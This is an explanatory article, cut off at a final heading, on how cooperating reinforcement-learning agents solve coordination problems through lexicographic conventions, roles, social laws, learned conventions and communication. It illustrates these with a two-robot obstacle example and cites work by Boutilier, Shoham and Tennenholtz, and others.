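# Social conventions, roles and communication as ways to coordinate learning agents

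## Why do agents with the same goal get in each other's way?

A multiagent system is a group of agents, meaning programs or robots that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions, in a shared environment. Examples include a team of soccer robots and a network of controllers for a city's traffic lights. The agents often share the same goal, so that whatever is good for one is equally good for all. They can still get in each other's way, because many tasks allow several equally good joint plans, and agents that each choose alone may carry out parts of different plans. This is called a coordination problem. Since the 1990s, researchers have worked on three main remedies: a social convention, which is a shared rule that ranks the plans; a role, which removes some of an agent's options beforehand; and communication, in which agents tell each other what they will do or what they know.

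Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step the agent observes the state (everything about the environment that matters for the task), takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The reward grades only the step just taken. To act well in the long run the agent estimates Q-values, where the Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward it can expect after taking that action there. If the agent acts as well as possible from then on, the Q-values satisfy

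Q(state, action) = expected immediate reward + γ × expected best Q-value in the next state,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, starts from guesses and after every step moves one Q-value a little toward the right-hand side of this equation. Under fairly mild conditions the guesses converge to the true values, and the agent then simply takes the action with the highest one. If two actions tie for first place, a lone agent can take either.

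With several agents, the environment responds to the joint action, the combination of what all of them do at one moment. In 1996 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier described this setting as a multiagent Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities that each joint action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that all the agents share. Q-values now belong to joint actions. As Buşoniu, De Schutter and Babuška (2005) recount in *Learning and Coordination in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, a technical report from Delft University of Technology, Boutilier argued that the coordination problem splits into separate problems, one per state. Each visit to a state is one play of a small game whose payoffs are the Q-values, and the agents need to make an effort to coordinate only in states with more than one best joint action.

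### Two robots and an obstacle

The standard small example comes from Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Two robots drive side by side in formation, robot 1 on the left and robot 2 on the right, and meet an obstacle. Each can go left, straight on or right. If both go left, or both go right, they pass the obstacle in formation, which is worth 10. If robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, they pass on opposite sides and break the formation, which is worth 0. Everything else ends in a collision. Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter printed the full table of Q-values again in a 2010 overview:

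| | Robot 2 left | Robot 2 straight | Robot 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 left | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Robot 1 straight | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Robot 1 right | −10 | −5 | 10 |

Suppose both robots have learned this table perfectly. Each robot compares its actions by the best result each could give if the other robot cooperated. That result is 10 for left, 10 for right and −5 for straight on. So each robot rules out straight on, but the table gives it no way to choose between left and right. More training would not help, because the values are already correct.

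If each robot tosses a coin to settle the tie, four outcomes are equally likely. Two give a reward of 10, one gives 0, and one is a collision that gives −c, so the expected reward is (20 − c)/4. With the table's c = 10, that is 2.5, a quarter of the maximum reward of 10. At c = 20 the expected reward is 0, the same as for breaking formation on purpose, and above 20 it is lower.

Working through the table suggests that cleverer robots would not do better. If robot 1 treats its partner's choice as a coin toss, going left averages 5 and going right averages 0, so it goes left. By the same calculation, robot 2 goes right. They split up and score 0, which is worse than they would average by tossing coins. If each robot instead foresees the other's reasoning, robot 1 goes right to join its partner, robot 2 goes left for the same reason, and they collide. This is the mishap that Buşoniu and colleagues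 describe, in which each robot makes a sensible guess about the other. Further rounds of foresight alternate between the split and the collision, so the robots never reach a 10 this way.

### Several equilibria and no way to pick one

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, calls each of the two good outcomes an equilibrium, a joint action from which no agent gains by changing its own part alone. From both-left, switching alone would drop robot 1 to −5 or −10 and robot 2 to −5 or 0. Both-right is just as stable. The definition states a condition that a solution meets, but it gives separate agents no procedure for arriving at the same solution. This gap is called the equilibrium selection problem. *A Concise Introduction to Multiagent Systems and Distributed AI* (Vlassis, 2003) defines coordination as the process by which a group settles on a single equilibrium,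 and also requires that no other joint action be better for everybody.

The further requirement matters because agents can be in equilibrium and still coordinate badly. If we extend the definition to agents that choose at random with fixed probabilities, the obstacle table has a third equilibrium, in which robot 1 goes left with probability 2/3 and robot 2 goes left with probability 1/3. Neither robot can gain by changing its probability alone, yet the expected value is only 10/3.

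The problem also arises when agents' goals only partly match. Buşoniu and colleagues also describe two cleaning robots at a junction between two wings of a building. Both would rather clean the left wing, which is smaller. The robot that gets it earns 3 and the other earns 2, but if both enter the same wing, each earns 0. There are again two stable divisions of the work, but now each robot has a favourite. There is also a random equilibrium, in which each robot goes left with probability 3/5 and expects to earn 6/5, less than the 2 it would earn from its less favoured division. More generally, according to the textbook chapter *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, an agent in a game with several equilibria may know every outcome and every agent's preferences and still have no clear choice.

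Real learners are usually worse off than the two robots because they do not start with a correct table. In *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, Wang and Sandholm distinguish two problems. The agents have to find out what game they are in, possibly from noisy payoffs that each receives independently, and they have to learn to play it together. The obstacle example is a useful test case because it assumes the first problem is already solved, so any remaining trouble comes only from coordination.

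Suppose n agents leave coordination to chance, each picking at random among k options, and the plan works only if all of them pick the same one. The first agent may pick anything, and each of the other n − 1 agents then matches it with probability 1/k, so the chance of success is (1/k)^(n−1), or k^(1−n). Two agents with two options succeed half the time. On average, four agents with three options succeed once in 27 attempts, and ten agents with two options succeed once in 512.

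Agents that all use the same odds are least likely to match when those odds are even. If both robots choose left nine times in ten, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If one favors left and the other favors right just as strongly, they match only 18 percent of the time. An arbitrary preference is therefore useful if the agents share it, which is more or less the whole idea behind a convention.

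A lack of coordination can also make agents misjudge their earlier choices, because Q-values of the kind defined above assume that the agents will pick the best joint action in every later state. Robots with no means of coordinating will rate any route that leads to the obstacle as worth 10, when they can expect only 2.5, so they would turn down a safe detour worth 6. The 2005 report by Buşoniu and colleagues describes a remedy that Boutilier published in 1999, which adds to each state a record of whether the agents have already coordinated there, so that planning can account for the risk of a mismatch. This gives the right comparison between the risky road and the detour, but it requires a lot of computation.

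### Why "just agree on left" asks for more than it seems

Whether telling the robots to go left solves the problem depends on what each robot knows about the other. Something is common knowledge when every agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Vlassis uses a classical puzzle to show what this adds to ordinary knowledge. Three girls are each wearing a red hat. Hats can be red or white, and each girl sees the other two hats but not her own. Someone asks them in turn whether they know their own hat's colour, and all say no. He then announces that at least one of them is wearing a red hat and asks again. This time the first two girls say no and the third says yes.

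The announcement matters even though every girl can already see two red hats. Before it, the first girl had to allow that her own hat might be white. In that case, the second girl might suppose that hers was white too, and that the third girl, seeing two white hats, might wonder whether all three were white. The announcement rules this out. After it, the first girl's "no" means that she sees at least one red hat. If the third girl's hat were white, the second would then have concluded that her own was red. She did not, so the third girl's hat is red.

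In the obstacle example, suppose a designer has given robot 2 the rule "go left", and robot 2 is unsure whether robot 1 has it too. Let p be the probability that robot 1 goes left. Going left is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p) to robot 2 and going right is worth 10(1 − p), so robot 2 should follow the rule only if p is at least 2/3. Robot 1 risks less by going left and needs a probability of only 1/3 that robot 2 will do the same. But robot 1 must also judge whether robot 2 is confident enough to go left, which depends on what robot 2 believes about robot 1, and so on. Common knowledge of the rule ends this regress. The thresholds also suggest that the robots could coordinate with somewhat less than common knowledge; how much less depends on how bad a collision would be. When one designer builds both robots, the designer can easily establish common knowledge by loading the same program into both,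 including the fact that both have it.

### What a central controller would change

A single controller that chose for both robots would have no coordination problem. It would treat the joint action as one action, learn its Q-values in the ordinary way, and pick either option if both-left and both-right tied. A tie causes trouble only when the robots break it separately, so the problem also disappears when there is just one best joint action. Team Q-learning, an early algorithm, relies on that assumption, which Buşoniu and colleagues judged to be rarely true in 2008 and, more mildly, "not always the case" in 2010.

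A central controller is not always possible. In Vlassis's example of robot soccer, no central agent can tell the players in real time whether to kick the ball. Where a controller is possible, it has to collect what every agent sees before it can decide anything, so delays and broken links can disrupt it, and if it fails, the whole team is affected. These are better reasons for doing without a controller than the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents (ten robots with three actions each have 59,049), because separate agents that learn Q-values for joint actions need a table of the same size.

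Some designers choose to do without a central controller. In 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 copies of the language model Claude to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the agents worked on one shared body of code without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system's kernel. No agent directed the others, InfoQ (2026) reports. These agents had to choose different tasks rather than matching ones, but choosing at random works poorly here too. With a hundred open tasks, 16 agents picking at random would all choose different ones only about 28 percent of the time. Carlini therefore used a lock. An agent claims a task by writing a small text file to a shared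 folder, and if two agents claim the same task, the version-control system forces the second to pick another. The file is in effect a message, and "first claim wins" is a convention. Some of the agents also specialised, for instance in documentation or code quality, which comes close to a role.

### Where each mechanism enters a decision

Combinations like this are common. The 2005 report by Buşoniu and colleagues describes the order in which the mechanisms apply within a single decision. An agent starts with all its available actions, and roles eliminate some of them. The agent then does the computationally demanding step of finding the joint actions that are good in the current state, such as the equilibria. If there is more than one, the agent uses a social convention to choose among them.

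A role might forbid robot 2 from going left at the obstacle. That removes the first column of the table, so both-right is the only remaining option worth 10. Robot 1 needs this information too, or it will still have two good options. With a convention, both robots compute the full table, find both-left and both-right, and use a shared rule to choose between them, such as a fixed ordering of agents and actions.

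Roles save more computation than conventions because they rule out actions before the agents evaluate joint actions. If each of ten agents has four actions and roles leave each with two, the number of joint actions to evaluate falls from 1,048,576 to 1,024. A convention leaves all 1,048,576. But roles can also rule out the best joint actions, because they are applied before anyone has worked out which ones are good. If roles forbid robot 1 to go left and robot 2 to go right, both joint actions worth 10 are lost, and the best remaining one is worth −5. A convention cannot cause this loss because it only chooses among joint actions already found to be good.

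Conventions and roles are less distinct in the literature than this order implies. Vlassis notes that when Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced social conventions in 1992, they meant limits on what a single agent may do in a given state, which is nearly what others call a role. Boutilier widened the term in 1996 to cover rules about joint actions. Sorting the mechanisms by when they act avoids most of the confusion.

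Agents can communicate at different stages of coordination. Before they settle on roles, they can tell each other how well suited each is to a given role, if they cannot work that out for themselves. Once they know which joint actions are good, a message can replace part of a convention. If the robots have agreed only that robot 1 chooses first, robot 1 can choose either side and announce its choice. If it announces "right", robot 2 goes right as well. Agents can also use messages to share observations that others lack, which roles and conventions cannot supply.

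## How does a fixed convention settle the choice?

A designer can stop two robots from breaking a tie in different ways by giving both the same rule for breaking it. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, considered conventions that a designer imposes as well as ones that agents learn. The imposed one works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, so researchers call it a lexicographic convention. The designer fixes an order of the agents and, for each agent, an order of its actions. In every state, each agent then goes through the same steps by itself:

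1. Find all the joint actions with the highest Q-value.
2. Sort them by the first agent's action, then by the second agent's action where the first agent's is the same, and so on.
3. Take the joint action at the top of the list.
4. Carry out your own part of it.

Buşoniu and colleagues apply this to the obstacle example. They rank robot 1 before robot 2 and, for both robots, left before right and right before straight on. Only both-left and both-right are worth 10, so the robots consider only these two. Both-left comes first because robot 1's left precedes its right. Both robots do this calculation, so both go left. They earn 10 every time without sending a message, whereas tossing coins would earn them 2.5 on average.

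Robot 2's order of actions doesn't affect the result here, because robot 1's choice leaves robot 2 only one good option. It would matter if robot 2 could also earn 10 by going straight on when robot 1 goes left. The order of the agents matters when their action orders conflict. If robot 2 listed right before left, the pair would go left if robot 1 came first in the agent order and right if robot 2 did. Either result is fine, as long as both robots use the same lists.

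In the first step, the agents have to discard inferior equilibria as well as outright failures. For example, in a game from Wang and Sandholm, three agents each choose a, b or c. They earn 10 if all choose the same, 5 if all choose differently, and −20 if exactly two match. The six ways of all choosing differently are also equilibria, because any agent that switches alone creates a matching pair. Suppose agent 1 lists a first and agent 2 lists b first. If the agents sort all nine equilibria, the top entry is a, b, c, which is worth only 5. They all choose a if they sort only the three joint actions worth 10.

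### Why the result is optimal

Boutilier states in Proposition 1 that if all the agents follow the lexicographic convention, their joint policy, which specifies what to do in every state, is optimal. If the Q-values are correct and every agent knows both orders, all the agents sort the same list and find the same joint action at the top. Each agent carries out its own part, so the team performs that joint action and never a mixture of two. The action has the highest Q-value in the state because the list contains only joint actions that do.

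Taking the highest Q-value in each state is also best in the long run. This is a standard result for a single agent, and a team that never splits behaves like a single agent whose actions are the joint actions. The Q-values assume that the team coordinates in every later state, and the convention makes this true. The robots are therefore right to turn down the detour worth 6, and they don't need to record where they have already coordinated.

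The proof would work with any shared rule that always picks exactly one entry from the list. The advantage of ordering agents and actions is that the rule is easy to write down. For ten agents with four actions each, the designer only has to order the agents and each agent's four actions, rather than rank 1,048,576 joint actions. The rule also doesn't refer to obstacles or robots, so a designer can reuse it wherever the agents can find the optimal joint actions.

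### Which agents need the rule

Even in a state with several optimal joint actions, some agents may have nothing to decide. An agent's action is potentially individually optimal if it belongs to at least one optimal joint action. At the obstacle, left and right meet this condition for both robots, but straight ahead does not. If a third robot follows some way behind and should go straight ahead, whichever side the others take, it has only one potentially individually optimal action. It can take that action without consulting any rule, and the other two can leave it out of the order.

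An agent with more than one potentially optimal action is weakly dependent on the others. If robot 1 is the only weakly dependent agent, it can safely take any of its potentially optimal actions, because each belongs to some optimal joint action and the other agents' actions are the same in all of them. Two weakly dependent agents can also choose safely in some cases. For example, if two robots at opposite ends of a warehouse each have two equally short routes to a shelf, all four combinations are optimal, so each robot can choose at random. The dependence is strong when one agent's choice has to fit another's, as it does at the obstacle.

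The convention needs to cover only the strongly dependent agents. If ten robots share a warehouse and two of them meet at an obstacle, the other eight can ignore the rule in that state. The savings are limited, however, because an agent must find the optimal joint actions before it can tell which of its own actions are potentially optimal. Vlassis points out that computing and storing the equilibria takes most of the time and memory the convention requires.

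### Laws that let each agent plan alone

The lexicographic convention requires every agent to work out what is best for the whole team, which is often unrealistic. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, cite a project that aimed to populate a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, individually programmed by members of the department. No programmer could anticipate what all the other robots would be trying to do. Robots could negotiate whenever their paths crossed, but that might mean negotiating at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, which forbids certain actions in certain states. If every robot must keep to the right of the path, none will collide head-on, and programmers can rely on this when they plan. Like a role, a social law removes actions before an agent plans, but in their model it applies to all agents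 alike.

They worked out several traffic laws for robots on a grid of n by n points. Robots that can't sense each other can still avoid collisions if they all keep moving along one closed loop that passes through every point. However, a robot may have to travel almost the whole loop to reach a neighbouring point, which takes nearly 10,000 steps on a grid of 100 by 100.

Robots that can detect others one step away can follow a much better law. It lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the fine one, with priority rules at the junctions and a set route through each block. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes at most about t + 2n time units, so a trip of length n can take about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The extra energy is negligible on long trips, because a waiting robot can switch itself off. These guarantees apply to sparsely populated grids,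 where the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n. For more crowded grids, Shoham and Tennenholtz give another law, under which a robot can reach any single goal within 4n time units, though a robot with several goals may need several laps.

They also studied how hard it is to find a good law automatically. The designer picks the states that agents may need to reach, called focal states. A law is useful if an agent can always get from any focal state to any other by a plan that obeys the law and works whatever the other agents lawfully do. The law must therefore forbid enough to keep agents from obstructing each other while still letting them reach their goals.

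Finding a useful law, or establishing that there is none, is NP-complete: a proposed law is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this by starting from a logic puzzle in which many statements of the form "x or y or not z" must all be true at once. They turn each statement into a step that an agent has to complete, and each part of the statement into an action that could complete that step. The action for x works only if the law forbids the action for "not x". A ban that lets an agent complete one step can therefore prevent it from completing another, so the designer can't choose the rules one by one.

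The problem stays NP-complete even if each state has only a few possible transitions. It becomes tractable if there is also a fixed number of focal states and short plans connect them through a predictable sequence of states. Dropping any of these added conditions makes it NP-complete again. The problem is also tractable for agents made up of separate components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, if only a few laws affect each component. In practice the difficulty is less serious than it would be for everyday planning, since the designer computes the law once, before the agents start. There may be several useful laws, and *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes minimality and simplicity as criteria for choosing among them.

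### What the agents have to agree on

A convention that the agents only partly share can be worse than none. If robot 2's copy lists right before left for both robots, robot 2 goes right while robot 1 goes left, and they break formation at every obstacle. If each robot tossed a coin instead, they would choose the same side half the time.

The agents also have to know which of them comes first. This is easy for two robots numbered in advance, but harder when the group keeps changing. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered numbering their robots and giving each its own time slots for moving. They decided against it, partly because it would be slow and partly because they wanted people to be able to add and remove robots without reprogramming the whole system. Their traffic law instead depends only on where the robots are and when they arrive.

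The most fragile assumption is that all the agents find the same set of optimal joint actions. Suppose that both-left and both-right are each worth exactly 10, but the robots have learned the values from experience and their estimates are slightly off:

| | Both left | Both right | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1's estimates | 10.00 | 9.98 | Left |
| Robot 2's estimates | 9.97 | 10.01 | Right |

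Neither robot sees a tie, so the convention never applies. They pass the obstacle on opposite sides and score 0. The robots would collide if the two rows were exchanged. Wang and Sandholm object to lexicographic conventions for this reason, since agents that receive noisy payoffs independently may never perceive a tie.

Better estimates alone do not solve the problem. If the errors are independent and equally likely to favour either side, each robot's preference is effectively a coin toss. The average over many such pairs is again 2.5, whether the errors are around 0.02 or a thousand times smaller. A particular pair may do worse than if it tossed coins, because it will repeat the same mismatch until its estimates change.

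The errors do damage because they differ between the robots. Two robots that learn in the same way from the same observations will have identical tables. If both tables put both-left at 10.00 and both-right at 9.98, the shared error leads both robots to go left, so they coordinate without a convention. Buşoniu and colleagues warn that agents can lose this consistency as soon as their perceptions differ.

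Wang and Sandholm address this by counting joint actions as tied if their estimated values are within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.05, both robots in the example see a tie, apply the convention and go left. With a tolerance of 0.03, robot 1 sees a tie but robot 2 does not, so they still go different ways.

Suppose every estimate is within e of the true value, and the true value of the best joint actions exceeds that of all others by at least g. The estimates of two tied values can then differ by up to 2e, while an inferior joint action appears worse than the best by at least g − 2e. A tolerance between 2e and g − 2e gives every agent the correct set of best joint actions, and such a tolerance exists if e is less than a quarter of g. At the obstacle, the next best value is 0, so g is 10 and the robots can find the correct set if all errors are below 2.5.

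Usually the agents don't know g, and a fixed tolerance might hide a real difference. Wang and Sandholm therefore let the tolerance shrink as the agents gain experience, but more slowly than the errors in their estimates. Eventually the tolerance is smaller than any real difference but still larger than the errors, and the agents identify the optimal joint actions with probability 1. They could then use a lexicographic convention to choose among these actions, although Wang and Sandholm's own agents learn which one to play.

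### Rules that leave a tie

A rule can also fail when everyone knows it and sees the same situation. In many countries drivers give way to traffic from the right. This settles who goes first when two cars approach a junction at right angles, or when cars arrive on three of its four roads, because one car has an empty road on its right. But if cars arrive on all four roads at once, every driver has someone on the right, so all of them have to wait. The lexicographic convention avoids this because it puts the agents in an order, which always has a first member.

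Shoham and Tennenholtz observe that naive traffic laws quickly lead to deadlocks. On their street grid, the robot that reaches a junction first goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. Because the streets are one-way, at most one robot on a row and one on a column can compete for an ordinary crossing, so column priority always settles which goes first.

### Unequal benefits

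At the obstacle, the robots share a reward and have no reason to care which side the convention picks. Drivers at a crossroads do care who goes first. Vlassis gives the following payoffs for two drivers, here called A and B, with A's payoff first:

| | B crosses | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A crosses | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| A stops | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two equilibria, one driver crosses and the other stops. Vlassis turns priority to the right into a lexicographic convention by ranking the driver from the right first and crossing before stopping. If A comes from the right, A crosses and gets a payoff of 1, while B stops and gets 0.

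B may envy A but can't gain by disobeying, since crossing as well would cause a crash and reduce B's payoff to −1. A would also lose by stopping. Under any convention that selects an equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone. If the drivers had no rule and each chose at random, then in equilibrium each would cross with probability 1/2, they would crash a quarter of the time, and each would expect a payoff of 0. The convention gives B the same 0 and raises A's payoff to 1. B would do better if a single coin toss that both drivers could see decided who goes first, since each would then expect 1/2.

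The way a convention orders the agents determines whether the advantage evens out. Drivers who come from the right about as often as from the left benefit about half the time, and a traffic light can give each direction priority in turn by changing colour. A permanent order always favours the same agents. If robot 1 always comes first in the earlier example of the two cleaning robots, it gets the smaller wing, worth 3, every time they meet, and robot 2 gets 2.

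Obeying the convention is a best reply only if the other driver is likely to obey it too. If B has a reputation for never stopping, A does better by waiting even when A has priority, and B benefits from ignoring the rule.

Obeying a social law may not be an agent's best reply, even when everyone else obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz's street law makes a robot pause inside a block for more than 2n time units. They show that robots that can restart easily would finish trips faster without this pause, so an owner who cared only about speed would have a motive to skip it. Their results assume that all agents obey, and they left open how much harm a few rogue agents could do. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that some laws may be irrational to follow when different designers build the agents, and argued that the theory had neglected whether social laws are stable.

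## How do agents arrive at a convention that nobody gave them?

Two robots that pass the same obstacle every day don't need a designer to rank left and right for them, because each can watch what the other does and adjust. In the 1996 paper that set out the lexicographic convention, Boutilier also described how agents could learn a convention in this way. Whenever the group reaches a state with several optimal joint actions, each agent goes through four steps:

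1. Count how often each of the other agents has taken each of its actions in this state.
2. Turn the counts into a belief. If robot 1 has gone left three times out of four, robot 2 expects it to go left again with a probability of about 3/4.
3. Find the action with the highest expected value given that belief, which is called a best reply.
4. If several actions are equally good replies, pick one of them at random.

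This is a form of fictitious play, which game theorists have studied since the 1950s. The agents can start with one imaginary observation of every action, so that a single real observation doesn't make them certain.

Suppose two agents earn 10 if they match and nothing if they don't. At first they have only the imaginary observations, so both toss a coin. If they match, each expects the other to repeat its action and so repeats its own. This strengthens both beliefs, and they keep matching from then on. If they miss, each copies what the other just did, and they miss again with their actions swapped. The counts are now level, so both toss a coin again. Until they match, they have an even chance of doing so at every second meeting, and the probability of failing ten such chances in a row is less than one in a thousand. Without the random choice in step 4, they could go on swapping actions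 forever.

Boutilier found that even ten agents with ten actions each had almost surely coordinated by the fourth play. If they chose at random, all ten would pick the same action about once in a billion plays. Agents that count each other's past actions coordinate much faster because each play gives every agent nine observations. After one play, an action that three of the others took looks twice as likely to succeed as an action that two of them took. The agents therefore shift toward whichever action happened to be most common, and because they have all observed nearly the same choices, most of them shift toward the same action.

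Unequal penalties slow the process. At the obstacle, robot 1 prefers left if it thinks the chance that robot 2 goes left is above 1/3, while robot 2 prefers left only if it thinks the chance that robot 1 does is above 2/3. If each starts with one imaginary observation of left and one of right, robot 1 goes left, robot 2 goes right, and they break formation. Both beliefs are then exactly at their thresholds, so at the second meeting both robots toss coins. If the coins disagree, the robots also choose different sides at the third and fourth meetings, and they don't toss again until the fifth. Boutilier gave an asymmetric game in which the agents could randomise only at every seventh meeting. If the agents have an even chance of coordinating each time they randomise, it takes about 35 meetings to reduce the probability of continued failure to 3 percent.

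The method also depends on agents seeing each other's actions clearly. In a case where agents saw these actions imperfectly, Boutilier found a 0.5 chance that they would never coordinate. An agent that always plays its best reply gets only the evidence that this reply produces, and if that evidence is ambiguous, a wrong belief can last indefinitely. His remedy was to have agents experiment by occasionally trying an action they believe to be inferior, since the different results can correct a wrong belief.

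### Learning the payoffs at the same time

These agents know what every joint action is worth and have to learn only about each other. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied agents that have to learn the payoffs too. They compared two kinds. An independent learner ignores its partner and keeps one Q-value for each of its own actions, which it updates after every play:

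new Q-value = old Q-value + λ × (reward − old Q-value),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. A joint-action learner keeps a Q-value for every combination of actions. It also counts its partner's actions, as in fictitious play, and uses the counts to work out what each of its own actions is worth on average. Both kinds choose partly at random, with a bias toward actions that look good, and become less random over time.

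In a game with a reward of 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, independent learners coordinated quickly. Over 100 trials, they ended up at each of the two good outcomes about half the time. Joint-action learners did only slightly better, although they had much more information. Claus and Boutilier explain that a joint-action learner averages its detailed table over its beliefs before it acts, and the average is roughly the number an independent learner gets directly from experience.

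Both kinds can settle on a poor outcome if a mismatch is expensive enough. Claus and Boutilier showed this with what they call the penalty game, where k is zero or negative:

| | B's first action | B's second action | B's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's first action** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **A's second action** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A's third action** | k | 0 | 10 |

Two joint actions are worth 10, and a third, in which both agents play their second action, is a safe equilibrium worth 2. Early in training B acts almost at random, so A's first and third actions each earn an average of (10 + k)/3, where k is the penalty, and its second earns 2/3. The second action therefore looks best when k is below −8. When k is −100, the first and third actions average −30, and both agents soon give them up. Once both play the second action, each is making the best reply to the other, so further experience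 confirms the choice. In the experiments, the larger the penalty, the less often the learners reached a joint action worth 10.

Another of their games shows how far the agents can get by improving one at a time. The best joint action is worth 11, but if only one agent tries for it, the team may lose 30. The learners first settled on a joint action worth 5. One agent then changed its action and raised the payoff to 6, and the other changed its own and raised it to 7. They stayed at 7 because they could reach 11 only by changing together.

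Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner will settle on some equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1, if they keep trying every action while the rate of random choices gradually falls to zero. The proof doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be good or that the agents will reach it quickly. An agent that has seen its partner do the same thing a thousand times needs many contrary observations before it expects something different. In early tests, agents that based their beliefs only on recent plays did considerably better.

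Joint-action learners have one advantage in the penalty game, which is that they can see from their tables that a payoff of 10 is possible. An optimistic agent could rate each action by the best result it might bring. That rules out the safe action, but it leaves both agents with two actions rated at 10 and no way to choose between them, which was the original coordination problem. This approach did badly in the experiments. When the agents also weighted each best result by how likely the partner was to choose the action it required, they reached a joint action worth 10 every time. Agents that combined optimism with ordinary expected value did too, and they received higher payoffs while learning. These experiments were preliminary and covered one small game, but they suggest that agents settle on the safe outcome because of how they explore, and that better exploration can avoid it.

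### When the attempt is not worth the risk

Agents that are still learning a convention can lose reward when they miscoordinate, and sometimes they would do better to avoid the coordination problem. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier (1999) adds a record of past coordination to each state, which agents use to decide, by expected value, whether to attempt coordination or avoid it.

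Suppose the robots at the obstacle, where the detour is worth 6, toss coins until they match and then repeat whatever worked. A successful crossing is worth 10, and a failed one averages −5. If the robots will pass this way only twice more, trying once and then taking the detour if they fail is worth (20 + 1)/2, or 10.5. Two detours are worth 12, so they should not try. If three trips remain, one attempt is worth 18.5 and three detours are worth 18, so they should try once and give up if they fail. With ten trips left, trying is worth about 85 and taking only detours is worth 60, so they should keep trying even after repeated failures.

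Whether agents should coordinate depends heavily on how often they can use the result. A convention that carries over from one obstacle to the next therefore gains value with each further obstacle. Boutilier also illustrated the benefits of generalising a convention in this way.

### Populations that meet in pairs

In a large population, an agent may seldom meet the same partner twice, so what it learns about one partner is of little use with the next. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, give the example of robots that have worked in a factory for five years when a new set of parts arrives. The robots can attach these parts with either of two widgets, both invented after the robots were built, but if two robots use different widgets, joining their parts requires an expensive conversion. The robots' designer couldn't have written a rule that named the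 widgets. Nor could the designer have told the robots to copy a particular robot, because robots come and go.

The remaining rules refer only to an agent's own history. Of these, Shoham and Tennenholtz studied highest cumulative reward most closely. Under this rule, an agent switches to another action if that action has earned it a higher total than its current one over the meetings it remembers. For example, if the reward is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a robot that has had one match and two mismatches with the first widget has a total of −1 for it. The total for the second widget, which it has never used, is 0, so the robot switches.

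They proved that if pairs meet at random and everyone follows this rule, the population will almost certainly reach a convention given enough time, and will then keep it. In this coordination game, the convention lasts because every later meeting yields a payoff of 1, which adds to the total of the action that everyone already uses.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that no rule of this kind can reliably produce a convention among n agents in fewer than some constant times n log n meetings. This is because an agent that hasn't met anyone has learned nothing, and random pairing takes a long time to reach the last few agents. With 100 agents, it takes about 260 meetings on average before every agent has taken part in at least one. In simulations of the coordination game, the highest cumulative reward rule came close to this limit. They also tried the rule on a version of the prisoner's dilemma,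 in which each agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does. It eventually leads to cooperation, but too slowly for most practical purposes.

In the simulations, which used 100 agents, the agents did worse when they waited for more evidence before changing their behaviour. Forgetting could help. In 3,010 of 4,000 runs with full memory, more than 85 percent of the agents had adopted the same action after 800 meetings. When agents erased their records each time they switched actions, this rose to 3,298 runs. An agent takes part in only about 16 of the 800 meetings, and some of its early partners have since changed their behaviour, so its old records are partly out of date. However, forgetting did harm when all the agents cleared their memories at fixed intervals, and shorter intervals gave worse results.

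Switching isn't free either. An organisation that changes its computer operating system has to pay for the change even if everyone else is moving the same way. In 1995 Walker and Wooldridge, in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both how far agents converged and how often they switched. In their simulation, 100 agents moved around a grid looking for food and could attack each other for it. Each agent began with one of four rules about who has precedence, such as the agent on the right or the agent above, and could change its rule after seeing which ones others used. Walker and Wooldridge tested 16 ways of deciding when to change, with 80 runs of about 300 interactions for each. Five of them show the pattern:

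| When an agent changes its rule | Agents on the most popular rule at the end | Changes per interaction | Most changes by any one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has seen another rule more often | 75% | 0.021 | 9 |
| The same, and it then clears its memory | 82% | 0.027 | 20 |
| The same as the first, but agents of one type share memories | 76% | 0.062 | 57 |
| The same as the first, but agents share memories of a successful rule | 99% | 0.022 | 26 |
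| It has seen another rule more than twice as often, and agents share memories of a successful rule | 80% | 0.012 | 4 |

Clearing an agent's memory after it changed rules helped here too, but agents switched more often. Sharing memories of successful rules led almost all agents to adopt the same rule, and Walker and Wooldridge said they were unsure why it worked so well. They tentatively preferred the last method in the table because it kept switching low. That seems right only if avoiding switches matters a lot, since a fifth of the agents were still using some other rule. None of these populations was completely settled, because newcomers with randomly chosen rules replaced agents that died during the runs.

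### Learners that want different conventions

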